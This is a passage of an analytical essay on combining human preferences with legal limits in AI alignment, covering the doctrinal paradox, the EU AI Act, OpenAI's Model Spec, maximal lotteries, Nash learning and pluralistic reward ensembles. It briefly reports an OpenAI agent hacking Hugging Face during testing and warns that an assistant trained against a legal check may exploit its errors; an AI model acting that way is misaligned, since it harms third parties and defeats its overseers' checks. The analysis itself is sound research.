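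Exclusion also has a limited scope. A duty of confidentiality may exclude curiosity and convenience as reasons for disclosure, but not a threat to someone's life. A developer can build this into a score by listing which merits still count when a rule applies. Votes on whole responses don't provide such a list, because they don't record voters' reasons. Frederick Schauer disagreed with Raz's account, arguing in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule can give way when the reasons against following it are especially strong. A large but finite K is a fair model of that view.

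Exceptions often depend on facts that voters can't see. An accusation of theft may be defamatory if false and lawful if true, and people comparing two versions of it usually don't know whether it is true. A reward model can apply the exception only if its features include whether the accusation is true.

A linear score can fail to express a legal standard even when its features record the relevant facts. For example, a food label has to list peanuts if the product contains them, and it is misleading if it lists them when the product doesn't. If one feature records whether the label lists peanuts and another records whether the product contains them, the label is lawful when both are true or both are false. In a linear score, the two lawful cases always have the same combined score as the two unlawful ones, so the lawful cases can't both score higher than both unlawful cases. Adding a third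 feature that records whether the label matches the product solves the problem, but someone has to know that the standard depends on this match.

The applicable law also varies from place to place. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which surveys research on designing AI systems to follow law, lists several places whose law might apply, including where the system runs, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. A score that takes only the prompt and response as inputs gives the same result everywhere. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the system location data and an up-to-date legal database for each jurisdiction while it runs. A developer can update such a database on the day a law changes, whereas a reward model keeps its old scores until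 someone retrains it.

In *Introducing the Model Spec*, which set out the first version of its rules, OpenAI said that the assistant should comply with applicable laws, and that legality can depend on where the developer and user are. For example, the assistant should refuse to give shoplifting tips, but should describe common shoplifting methods to a shop owner who wants to prevent theft. Much of the information in the two answers is the same, so a score based on the answer alone could not permit one and forbid the other.

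Votes are an especially poor source for rights. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that they can protect a person even when the public as a whole would be better off without that protection. A score can respect a right if the developer sets L by what the right protects, regardless of how many people want to breach it. When two rights conflict, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and a politician's privacy, courts often balance them according to the circumstances. A weighted score is closer to this balancing than strict priority is, although courts take their weights from statutes and earlier cases, not from a survey.

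Some laws require an explanation as well as an outcome. Kolt and colleagues point out that in American administrative law, the legality of a decision turns on the reasons given for it, so the same decision can be lawful with one explanation and unlawful with another. In an even more direct example, US credit rules require a lender that turns down an application to give its main reasons, at least on request. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score.

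A developer could train a reward model to favour responses that contain reasons, but the stated reasons also have to be the real ones. Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for explaining a model's outputs, including monitoring the reasoning it writes out before answering, are often unreliable.

### When majorities agree on each element but not on the verdict

Legal tests usually have several elements. For each element, a majority can find that it is met, while a different majority finds that the whole test isn't. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. For example, under a simplified test, a reply is defamatory if it is false and would damage someone's reputation. Three groups of equal size judge the same reply.

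| Group (illustration) | Is it false? | Is it damaging? | Is it defamatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second third | Yes | No | No |
| Final third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 67% | Yes, 67% | No, 67% |

Even when everyone applies a legal test correctly, majority answers on its separate elements can imply that a reply is unlawful while most people judge it lawful. Suppose two-thirds judge it lawful, and people prefer the reply to a refusal exactly when they think it lawful. A Bradley–Terry fit then scores the reply 0.69 above the refusal, and the assistant will usually give it. A developer who takes the majority answer on each element and then applies the test will block it.

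Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is as general for judgments as Arrow's is for rankings. When propositions are connected in this way, no rule for combining judgments can do all of the following: accept every set of consistent individual judgments, give everyone equal influence, treat each proposition alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective judgments.

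The contradiction cannot arise when majorities are large enough. If more than 75% of people think each of two elements is met, more than half must think both are. With three elements, the required share rises to 83%. When majorities are narrower, the developer has to choose between the two procedures. Asking about each element suits a legal standard better, because it shows which part of the test a reply fails, and the person affected can dispute that finding. However, the assistant may then withhold a reply that two thirds of people think is lawful.

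Adding up scores for the elements can also give the wrong result. Suppose one reply is 95% likely to be false and 40% likely to be damaging, while another is 65% likely to be false and 65% likely to be damaging. Civil courts commonly require each element to be more likely than not, and by that standard only the second reply is defamatory. But the sum is 1.35 for the first and 1.30 for the second, so any cut-off on the sum that blocks the second also blocks the first. Scoring each reply by the lower of its two figures, 0.40 for the first and 0.65 for the second, solves this problem.

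### Three standards in practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a list of practices, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. One of them covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same output, such as a report that someone seems frightened, may therefore be lawful in a video game, unlawful in an office and lawful in a factory's safety system. A score can reflect these differences if it takes the setting and purpose as inputs.

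Other bans in the Act concern conduct that does not appear in any single response. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, but that scraping happens before an assistant answers anyone. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, and normally need authorisation from a court or independent authority first. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. People comparing two pleasant replies are unlikely to notice that harm.

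The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material will apply from 2 December 2026. Viewers can't tell from an intimate image whether the adult shown consented, which largely determines whether the image wrongs that person. Consent isn't at issue with child sexual abuse material, but developers couldn't put it to a vote because showing examples to voters would be a crime in most countries.

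The American government's rules on ideological neutrality are conditions for selling to federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A later president could revoke the order, so a vendor has to check which terms apply when it signs a contract.

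A balanced answer about basic income might do well in a public vote and satisfy these rules, but compliance also depends on what the developer intended and disclosed. Suppose two assistants give the same one-sided answer, one because its developer secretly trained it to take that side and the other because a user asked for a persuasive essay. Only the first breaches the neutrality principle. The order also lets vendors disclose any ideological judgments through documents such as specifications and evaluations. Scores for individual answers don't show whether a vendor has done so.

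American obscenity law comes closer to making public opinion part of the legal test. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three conditions, all of which a work must meet to be obscene:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex.
- The work depicts sexual conduct defined by state law in a patently offensive way.
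- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries use community standards for the first two conditions. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court ruled that juries may not use those standards for the third, which depends on whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work. The Court reasoned that a work's value doesn't depend on how widely the local community accepts it.

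A survey of the relevant community could provide evidence on the first two conditions, but pooling communities would distort it. If 30% of people in one town and 70% in another of equal size find a work patently offensive, the combined figure of 50% describes neither town. For the third condition, even a survey in which 90% of a town called a novel worthless wouldn't prove that it lacked serious value. Because a work must meet every condition to be obscene, serious value protects it however offensive people find it. A score that subtracted offensiveness from value would remove that protection if people found the work offensive enough.

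### Law as a source of limits

Kolt and colleagues argue that developers should make much more use of law. They describe three ways: training AI systems to obey the content of legal rules, borrowing lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, and copying legal structures such as a trustee's duties. For the first, they suggest holding an AI system to the rules that would apply to a person in its position, even if those rules don't legally bind the system. An AI agent building a website, for example, would check the licence for each item of content before using it. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

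People who favour legal standards mainly cite legitimacy. In a democracy, legislators answer to voters and courts explain their rulings, whereas companies write the rules for their own assistants with little outside scrutiny. That accountability is an advantage when the public is divided. People who lose a vote in parliament had representatives there and can campaign to change the law, but those whose preferences are outweighed in a reward model may never learn that preferences were aggregated.

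*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares an AI model to a judge. A judge facing a new case looks for patterns in earlier ones, much as a model draws on patterns in its training data. When several answers fit the earlier cases equally well, the judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Developers try to instil principles in models for much the same purpose. Caputo links the written principles of Constitutional AI to Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying values. He links methods that reason from past examples to Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy.

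Judges publish reasons, which later courts use to decide how far a ruling extends. Pairwise votes come without reasons, so nobody can tell whether a vote for the balanced account of basic income should also apply to questions about vaccines. But the comparison between votes and precedents has a weakness, because a Bradley–Terry fit gives every vote the same weight. A precedent binds a judge because of the authority of the court that set it, so one supreme court ruling outweighs a thousand contrary rulings by lower courts.

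Law is often vague and contested, which is one objection to relying on it. Kolt and colleagues reply that all rules written in ordinary language have this problem, and that legal systems at least have established ways to handle it, such as precedent and rules for interpreting statutes. This reply is persuasive when law is compared with company documents, which usually offer only a few examples for a principle such as upholding fairness. It is less persuasive for an assistant that has to answer immediately, because courts often settle what a vague law means years after someone has acted on it, and the assistant can only predict what a court would decide. Kolt and colleagues accept that the legal reasoning of current AI systems is still limited.

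Law can also be too lenient or too strict. It permits many unkind and misleading things, so Kolt and colleagues treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient. It can be too strict if always followed, because legislators write many laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, would follow the rules more rigidly than most people want. This is a good argument against giving every minor rule strict priority, but a weaker one against giving priority to serious prohibitions, especially if the developer includes the defences the law allows, such as necessity.

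The hardest objection concerns unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system clearly shouldn't obey laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with little political power. Letting an AI system choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible standard.

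Unjust laws pose this problem less often for assistants than for officials, because people can usually decline to help enforce such a law without breaking it. For example, an assistant can often lawfully refuse to write propaganda for a persecuting government. But a law may compel an action, such as handing over a dissident's messages, or forbid a true answer about a massacre. Someone then has to decide whether to include the law among the limits at all, and the law may have little or no democratic legitimacy.

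### Applying the limit before the ranking

Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound", which suggests a way to combine it with public preferences. A developer could generate several candidate responses, remove those that fail a legal check, which serves as the explicit limit described earlier, and return the remaining response with the highest preference score.

If the check makes no mistakes and some lawful response is available, this picks the same response as the combined score s, but the developer doesn't have to choose K. Preferences can matter a lot in that last step, since the law usually permits both the argued and the balanced answer about basic income.

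The developer also has to remove unlawful responses before fitting the scores, because votes on them can change which lawful answer ranks first. Suppose response C repeats the balanced account (B) but adds a defamatory claim about a named economist, and people vote as they did in the earlier illustration with the clumsy rewording, where 60% preferred the argued answer (A) to B. If the developer fits scores to all the votes and then removes C, B comes first. If the developer removes C before fitting, only the votes between A and B count, and A comes first.

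A legal check will often give a probability instead of a certain verdict, so it needs a cut-off. If missing an unlawful response is m times as bad as blocking a lawful one, the expected harm is lowest when the developer blocks any response whose probability of being unlawful exceeds

1/(1 + m)

The cut-off is 10% when m is 9 and 1% when m is 99. A developer can choose a high m for instructions on building weapons and a lower one for minor copyright questions. This brings back a trade-off, but it is between two kinds of mistake, and the popularity of an unlawful response doesn't affect it.

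The check can also become less reliable if the developer trains the assistant to pass it, because the assistant may learn to exploit the check's mistakes. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry about legal benchmarks and recommend supplementing them with red-teaming, in which testers look for cases that the benchmarks don't cover.

### Levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority and gives higher levels strict priority over lower ones.

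| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages | Root rules; system messages can also change the Model Spec's system-level rules |
| Developer | Businesses building on the model, and some defaults | Higher levels; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | People using the model, and some defaults | Higher levels; users can also change the defaults explicitly |
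| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels, even by implication |

The assistant first identifies every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. Quoted text and the results of tools such as web searches have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it to them.

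Discarding an instruction is closer to Raz's exclusion than to giving it a low weight. Ten messages asking for help with a bomb have no more force than one, because the root rule excludes them all. By contrast, OpenAI says the assistant will generally comply when a user asks to be insulted, because the request has more authority than the policy against abuse. Several responses may comply with every remaining instruction, and preference scores can help choose among them.

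Root rules are mostly prohibitions, covering violations of law as well as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. When two root principles conflict, the assistant should default to doing nothing. This is sensible when both principles are prohibitions, because inaction usually satisfies both. It is less safe when the law requires action. For example, an assistant that manages an employer's accident reports might break the law by failing to send one. The Model Spec also allows companies to adapt the assistant to local laws, and OpenAI commits to being open about significant adaptations, especially those that could affect fundamental human rights. Users in a country with unjust laws would then at least know that the law had shaped the assistant's answers.

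OpenAI gives a reason to write such limits down even for a very capable model. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the decisions about what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate them. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which also needs interpretation and rulings on particular cases. The comparison is limited because OpenAI both writes the rules and decides what they mean, whereas independent courts usually settle disputes about a constitution.

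OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values it is now organised around: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the levels of authority remain fundamentally the same, but the description of root rules now emphasises violations of applicable laws and the exposure of private information more.

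The revision also made the control of side effects a user-level principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. It had been a root rule, and thezvi regrets the change because users can explicitly override user-level principles. Users can reasonably accept the risk that an assistant will disrupt their own files, but they can't waive the rights of others a side effect might harm, so the root rule on applicable laws becomes more important.

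Putting a rule at the root level doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. According to CNA, OpenAI said when it announced the revision that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. CNA also notes that OpenAI came under scrutiny after disclosing that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI has published test scenarios covering the Model Spec and reports the results separately for each section. This is better than reporting a single average, in which perfect scores for tone could hide failures to obey the law.

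## Methods that keep the disagreement

After a developer has removed unlawful and unacceptable responses, people may still disagree about the rest. Instead of giving each response a single score, the developer can choose responses by lottery, predict the outcome of each pairwise contest directly, train several reward models that represent different views, or have the public vote on written principles.

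### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities over responses that no other response or lottery beats in expected majority margin. The margin of A over B is the share of people who prefer A to B minus the share who prefer B to A. In the 40/35/25 profile whose majorities form a cycle, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20.

The lottery is the solution to a game. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the other one. A player who always picks the same response loses to an opponent who picks whatever beats it, so the safest strategy is a random mix. In a three-way cycle, every response has to break even against this mix:

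- A: 0.30 × p_B - 0.20 × p_C = 0
- B: 0.50 × p_C - 0.30 × p_A = 0
- C: 0.20 × p_A - 0.50 × p_B = 0

The solution is A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B beats C by a large margin. The lottery gives B the lowest probability because each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and C beats A only narrowly.

If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. So in the clumsy rewording example, it picks the argued answer however many poor versions of the balanced answer the developer adds. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can, however close they are. For instance, if A and B are the only responses and they tie, a maximal lottery can give A any probability. Adding a version of B that ties with B and gets 50.1% of the vote against A forces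 A's probability to zero.

The lottery keeps disagreement only when majorities conflict with one another. If the public splits 60/40 between two answers, the lottery always picks the more popular one, which is more one-sided than the 98% that Bradley–Terry training produced earlier.

A response can also lose probability by gaining support, which is hard to explain to the people who moved it up. Suppose 10% of the public in the cyclic profile had ranked the responses A, C, B instead of A, B, C. B would then beat C by only 30 points, and the lottery would give A 37.5%, B 25% and C 37.5%. If those people moved B above C, B's probability would fall from 25% to 20%.

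### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can calculate a maximal lottery exactly for a short list of responses, using the margin for every pair. An assistant has far too many possible responses for that, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al.) adapts the idea. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The model then compares the assistant's responses with those from other versions of the assistant, and training raises the probability of responses that tend to win.

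As in ordinary training, a penalty keeps the assistant close to the reference model. With a penalty of strength τ, training aims for a balance at which

probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(win rate / τ)

where the win rate is the response's average predicted share of the vote against the assistant's own responses. In the cyclic profile, with equal starting odds and τ at 0.1, the assistant would give A about 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24%. Bradley–Terry training with β at 0.1 gave 33%, 65% and 2%, although the two penalties work on different scales and aren't directly comparable.

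The method produces a trained assistant but no score that the developer can inspect. It also takes more computation, because the assistant has to keep generating competing responses and the preference model has to judge them in pairs. Comparing 100 responses with each other takes 4,950 judgments, whereas a reward model scores each response once, for a total of 100 scores.

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that Nash learning is more pessimistic than training on a reward, because it trains the assistant against the worst possible opponent. They propose moving from one response to another at random, favouring moves to responses that people prefer to the current one. The assistant then gives each response with a probability equal to the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

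They also show that if a preference model's predictions are close to differences between single scores, their method and Nash learning both give nearly the same result as training on a reward. The first round of training recovers a reward-based solution, and the second makes most of the correction for what the scores miss. A developer could therefore first measure how poorly single scores fit the preferences, for example with the triangle test described earlier, and use the more expensive training only where the fit is poor.

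### How much benefit each method can lose

Pairwise votes don't reveal how much people gain from a response, so any method that relies on them may choose one with a low average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average benefit / average benefit achieved

They assume that each response gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1. Each person votes by the Bradley–Terry curve applied to their own benefits, multiplied by a number η that sets how consistently people choose. The main results assume unlimited votes and treat one prompt at a time. The bounds for large η are:

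| Setting | Bradley–Terry policy | Maximal lottery or Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for leaving the reference model | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | About η/2 |
| Limited distance from the reference model | Grows at least exponentially with η; unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs | About η/2 |

The second row compares against the best policy within the same distance of the reference model. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as the Bradley–Terry policy.

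The lottery's bound follows from the shape of the curve. With η at 5, someone who gains the maximum of 1 from a response picks it 99.3% of the time, or 49.3 percentage points above an even split. That is about 0.49 points for each 0.01 of benefit, compared with about 1.25 points for someone with a very small gain. Per unit of benefit, a small gain can therefore have up to 2.53 times as much influence on the vote as the largest gain.

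The lottery never loses to a fixed response in expected votes. So the people who would be better off with that response can gain at most 2.53 times as much from it in total as the others would lose. Its average benefit is then at most 2.53 times the lottery's. For any η, the limit is

(η/2) × (1 + exp(-η))/(1 - exp(-η))

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. At η = 5, this distortion means the public gets at least 39% of the best achievable average benefit.

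This is a strong worst-case argument for the lottery, but developers also care about typical cases, which the bounds don't describe. The guarantee also depends on people voting less consistently when they have less at stake. In the earlier example, where 51% gain 0.1 from A and 49% gain 0.9 from B, the lottery would choose A every time if people always voted for the response they prefer, even though B's average benefit is more than eight times A's. Gölz and colleagues explain that when people vote this way, the worst case for even a randomised method gets worse as the number of responses grows.

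### Whether a lottery treats users fairly

A lottery can give two users different responses to the same question for no reason that either could recognise. In the cyclic profile, half of the users who ask about basic income would get an argued answer and 30% would get a refusal. Treating like cases alike is a basic principle of fairness, so a user who was refused could reasonably complain.

One reply is that equal treatment can mean an equal chance. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery partially satisfies each claim. But users aren't competing for an argued answer, since an assistant can give it to all of them. Broome's argument applies better to the choice of a policy, because an assistant can't follow three incompatible policies for everyone at once. A developer could choose one response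 by lottery and give it to all users for a year. This would treat users alike, but those who disliked the response would be stuck with it for the whole year.

A second reply is that assistants already vary their answers at random. This is a good reply when only the wording varies, but a much weaker one when chance decides whether the assistant helps at all. Users can also ask again, and if each request has a 30% chance of refusal, someone who asks three times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. A lottery is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit, but it suits questions where every possible response is acceptable.

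### Models without a single score

The general preference model gives each response several numbers instead of one. Its creators, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, wanted to predict cyclic votes without having to run a model on every pair of responses. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the model predicts

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-s)), where s = a_i × b_j - b_i × a_j

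If b is 1 for every response, s is a_i - a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Letting b vary between responses allows cycles. The numbers below reproduce all three vote shares in the cyclic profile, which is impossible with only one score per response.

| Response (illustration) | a | b | Contest | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | A over B | 65% |
| B | 0 | 0.62 | B over C | 75% |
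| C | -1.77 | -0.41 | C over A | 60% |

The model can reproduce any pattern of vote shares strictly between 0% and 100% if it assigns enough numbers to each response. Developers train it on ordinary pairwise votes and run it once per response, so it needs little more compute than a reward model. It doesn't rank the responses, so the developer still needs a method such as Nash learning to train an assistant with it. It also predicts only pooled vote shares, not which opinions the same people hold.

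Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on artificial cycles of AI responses, in which response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. Bradley–Terry models give each response a single score, which can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so they could get at most 67% right. The test confirms that the general preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them, because the researchers built these cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons.

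The model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test that asks which of two responses is better. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model as the base, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Handling cycles probably doesn't explain these gains, because each RewardBench item compares one preferred response with one rejected response, and a single score can fit any one comparison. The additional numbers may instead have made the model more flexible or easier to train. That would fit the much smaller gain with the larger base model, which had less room to improve.

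Assistants trained with the general preference model also had higher win rates against GPT-4 Turbo than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges the answers. But their answers tended to be longer, and AI judges often rate longer answers higher. After a correction for length, they did worse in ten of twelve comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may cover more of what a user wants, but the corrected results give little support for the claim that modelling cycles improves an assistant.

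Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a further weakness. For any fixed number of values per response, there are cycles that the general preference model can't represent together with another response that beats every member of the cycle. Their hybrid model avoids this by adding an ordinary score:

s = (r_i - r_j) + cyclic part

A response with a high enough r can then beat everything in the cycle, whatever the cyclic part contains. In tests on artificial data with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the hybrid learned more quickly than the general preference model to rank the dominant response first, and it reached higher final accuracy.

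On RewardBench 2, a harder test with four responses per question, the results were close:

| Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Smaller base model | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid model, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The hybrid's lead of about one point is hard to attribute to cycles. When Huang and colleagues removed technical features unrelated to the split, such as a limit on the size of scores, accuracy changed by up to one point and sometimes improved. They also report that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ordinary ranking, because its numbers didn't average zero as the theory requires.

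A better test would compare the hybrid with a Bradley–Terry model that has the same number of extra parameters but still combines them into one score. It would also use contested prompts and have many people judge every pair of responses. If the hybrid predicted new votes better only on prompts whose votes fail the triangle test, the improvement would probably come from representing preferences that don't fit on one scale.

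### Several reward models at once

Another approach treats a divided public as a mixture of people with different but consistent rankings. The developer trains one reward model for each ranking and gives each model a weight. In the cyclic profile, three rankings with weights of 40%, 35% and 25% reproduce every vote share, although no single ranking can.

Developers can group people by demographics or voting record and train a reward model for each group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may supply too few votes. The paper's method works without data on who cast each vote. It looks for a weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble, that is pairwise calibrated. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of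 responses, the models that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it.

The method takes the vote share for each pair as input and works best with several votes per pair. The developer trains one reward model, finds the pairs where the ensemble's predictions are least accurate, trains another model to reduce those errors, and adjusts the weights. This produces a small set of reward models, each of which can be used to train its own assistant.

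Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but a modest number of reward models can come close. If we picked k people at random and could copy each one's preferences exactly, the expected squared error on a pair with vote share p would be

p × (1 - p)/k

which is never more than 1/(4k). So some ensemble of 25 reward models has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical error of about ten percentage points. Training and running 25 assistants would still be expensive.

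In experiments, the ensembles matched vote shares better than the best possible single reward model, and the reward models within each ensemble differed from one another. But the single model in this comparison predicts that everyone prefers the same response, so on a 60/40 pair its predicted vote share is off by at least 40 points. A Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities would be a harder baseline to beat.

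The more serious problem is that a calibrated ensemble may contain views that nobody holds. The two camps described earlier order three responses A, B, C and C, B, A, so they split 50/50 on every pair. An ensemble with the orders B, A, C and C, A, B produces the same splits and is therefore perfectly calibrated. If the developer offered users each reward model's favourite, they would see B and C, although half of them want A. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous votes can't identify the real mixture, and they aim only to match the vote shares. A developer who wants users to find their own views in the ensemble also has to collect linked answers or ask for the best of three.

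An ensemble could also include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the public unusually often, does limited damage to calibration. This guarantee is weak when the public is divided. If the calibration error is a typical ten points and even the best reward model disagrees with people at least 8% of the time, no model can count as an outlier under one natural setting of the definition. How often a model disagrees with the public is also a poor test of whether its views are acceptable, so the developer still needs separate limits on what each assistant may say.

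### Serving users from several views

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use an ensemble. The assistant can show several answers or combine them into one, pick the view that matches a preference the user has stated, or sample a view at random according to its weight.

Showing several answers suits open questions such as whether to support basic income, because the user can see where people disagree. Several answers take longer to read, though, and this method doesn't work when the assistant has to take a single action. Combining the answers into one saves reading time, but someone has to decide how much space each view gets.

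Sampling preserves the overall variety of responses. The table compares it with the single-score and lottery methods, assuming that each reward model's assistant always gives the response that the model scores highest.

| Method (illustration) | 60/40 split between A and B | Cyclic profile: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training, β = 0.1 | 98% / 2% | 33% / 65% / 2% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% / 0% | 50% / 20% / 30% |
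| Sampling a view by its weight | 60% / 40% | 40% / 35% / 25% |

Sampling is the only one of the three that gives a minority's favourite response in proportion to the support it has. It suits creative work, where Halpern and colleagues expect it to counter the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring responses. It works less well for advice, because many users will get an answer based on a view they don't share. It also misses compromises. For the two camps that rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, it never gives B, which nobody ranks last.

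Letting users choose a view avoids both problems for them, because each user gets the same kind of answer every time. The assistant can also infer the choice. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that adjust a shared model to each user with a few numbers, estimated from a handful of that person's comparisons.

This kind of personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Supporters and opponents of basic income might each hear only their own side's case and take it for a neutral summary. Halpern and colleagues therefore prefer a small ensemble to a separate model for every user. That limits how finely an assistant can tailor its answers, but even two models would be enough to separate supporters from opponents.

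Asking users to choose is safer than inferring their views, because they know they made a choice and can change it. A developer could also let users set the length, tone and directness of answers while keeping the facts and the main opposing arguments the same for everyone. Personalisation is easiest to defend when it affects only the user, which rules out cases like the false rumour about a neighbour.

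### Principles chosen by the public

People who disagree about particular answers may still agree on general rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested this with about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and others describe the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

The participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. These were approval votes on single statements rather than pairwise comparisons.

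Polis also keeps each person's votes together and groups people who vote alike. It found two opinion groups, although they agreed on most statements. To find statements with support in both, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. A statement's score is the product of the groups' estimates. Suppose one group contains 70% of participants and the other 30%. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 20% in the smaller has 72.5% support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49, although its overall support is slightly lower. The measure therefore protects a smaller group from being outvoted, provided Polis has identified it as a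 group.

The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, combined similar ideas, and rewrote the statements with wide support as instructions for comparing responses. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and human judges found them similarly helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public model was more likely to reframe a question positively where the other would refuse. These results show that a developer can use public principles without an obvious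 loss of quality. They are weaker evidence that public participation made the model better, because a small group of experts could have written the same principles. Asking people in each opinion group whether the trained model follows the principles they supported would test representation more directly.

Voting on principles still leaves the problem of combining preferences. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by combining views about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when those principles conflict.

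The first choice is which statements to include. Group-aware consensus leaves out statements that divide the groups, such as a proposal to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. The constitution then doesn't cover those questions, so the model's behaviour on them depends on its earlier training or another rule. The method also favours vague statements, since nearly everyone can agree that an AI system should be fair, even if they disagree about what fairness requires.

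The next choice is how to apply the principles. In Constitutional AI, an AI model compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices train a preference model that scores each response. This again reduces disagreement to a single score, but the disagreement is now among principles instead of people. If the training procedure draws one principle at random for each comparison, a principle's influence depends on how many similar ones are on the list. Suppose five principles favour a balanced answer about basic income and five favour one that argues for a position. Merging two of the first five into one reduces the share of comparisons that the balanced answer wins from 50% to 44%, although no participant has changed their mind.

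Principles can even produce a cycle. A principle of directness might rank the argued answer (A) first, the balanced one (B) second and the refusal (C) third. A principle of neutrality might give the order B, C, A, and a principle of staying out of politics C, A, B. With equal weights, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with Condorcet's three groups.

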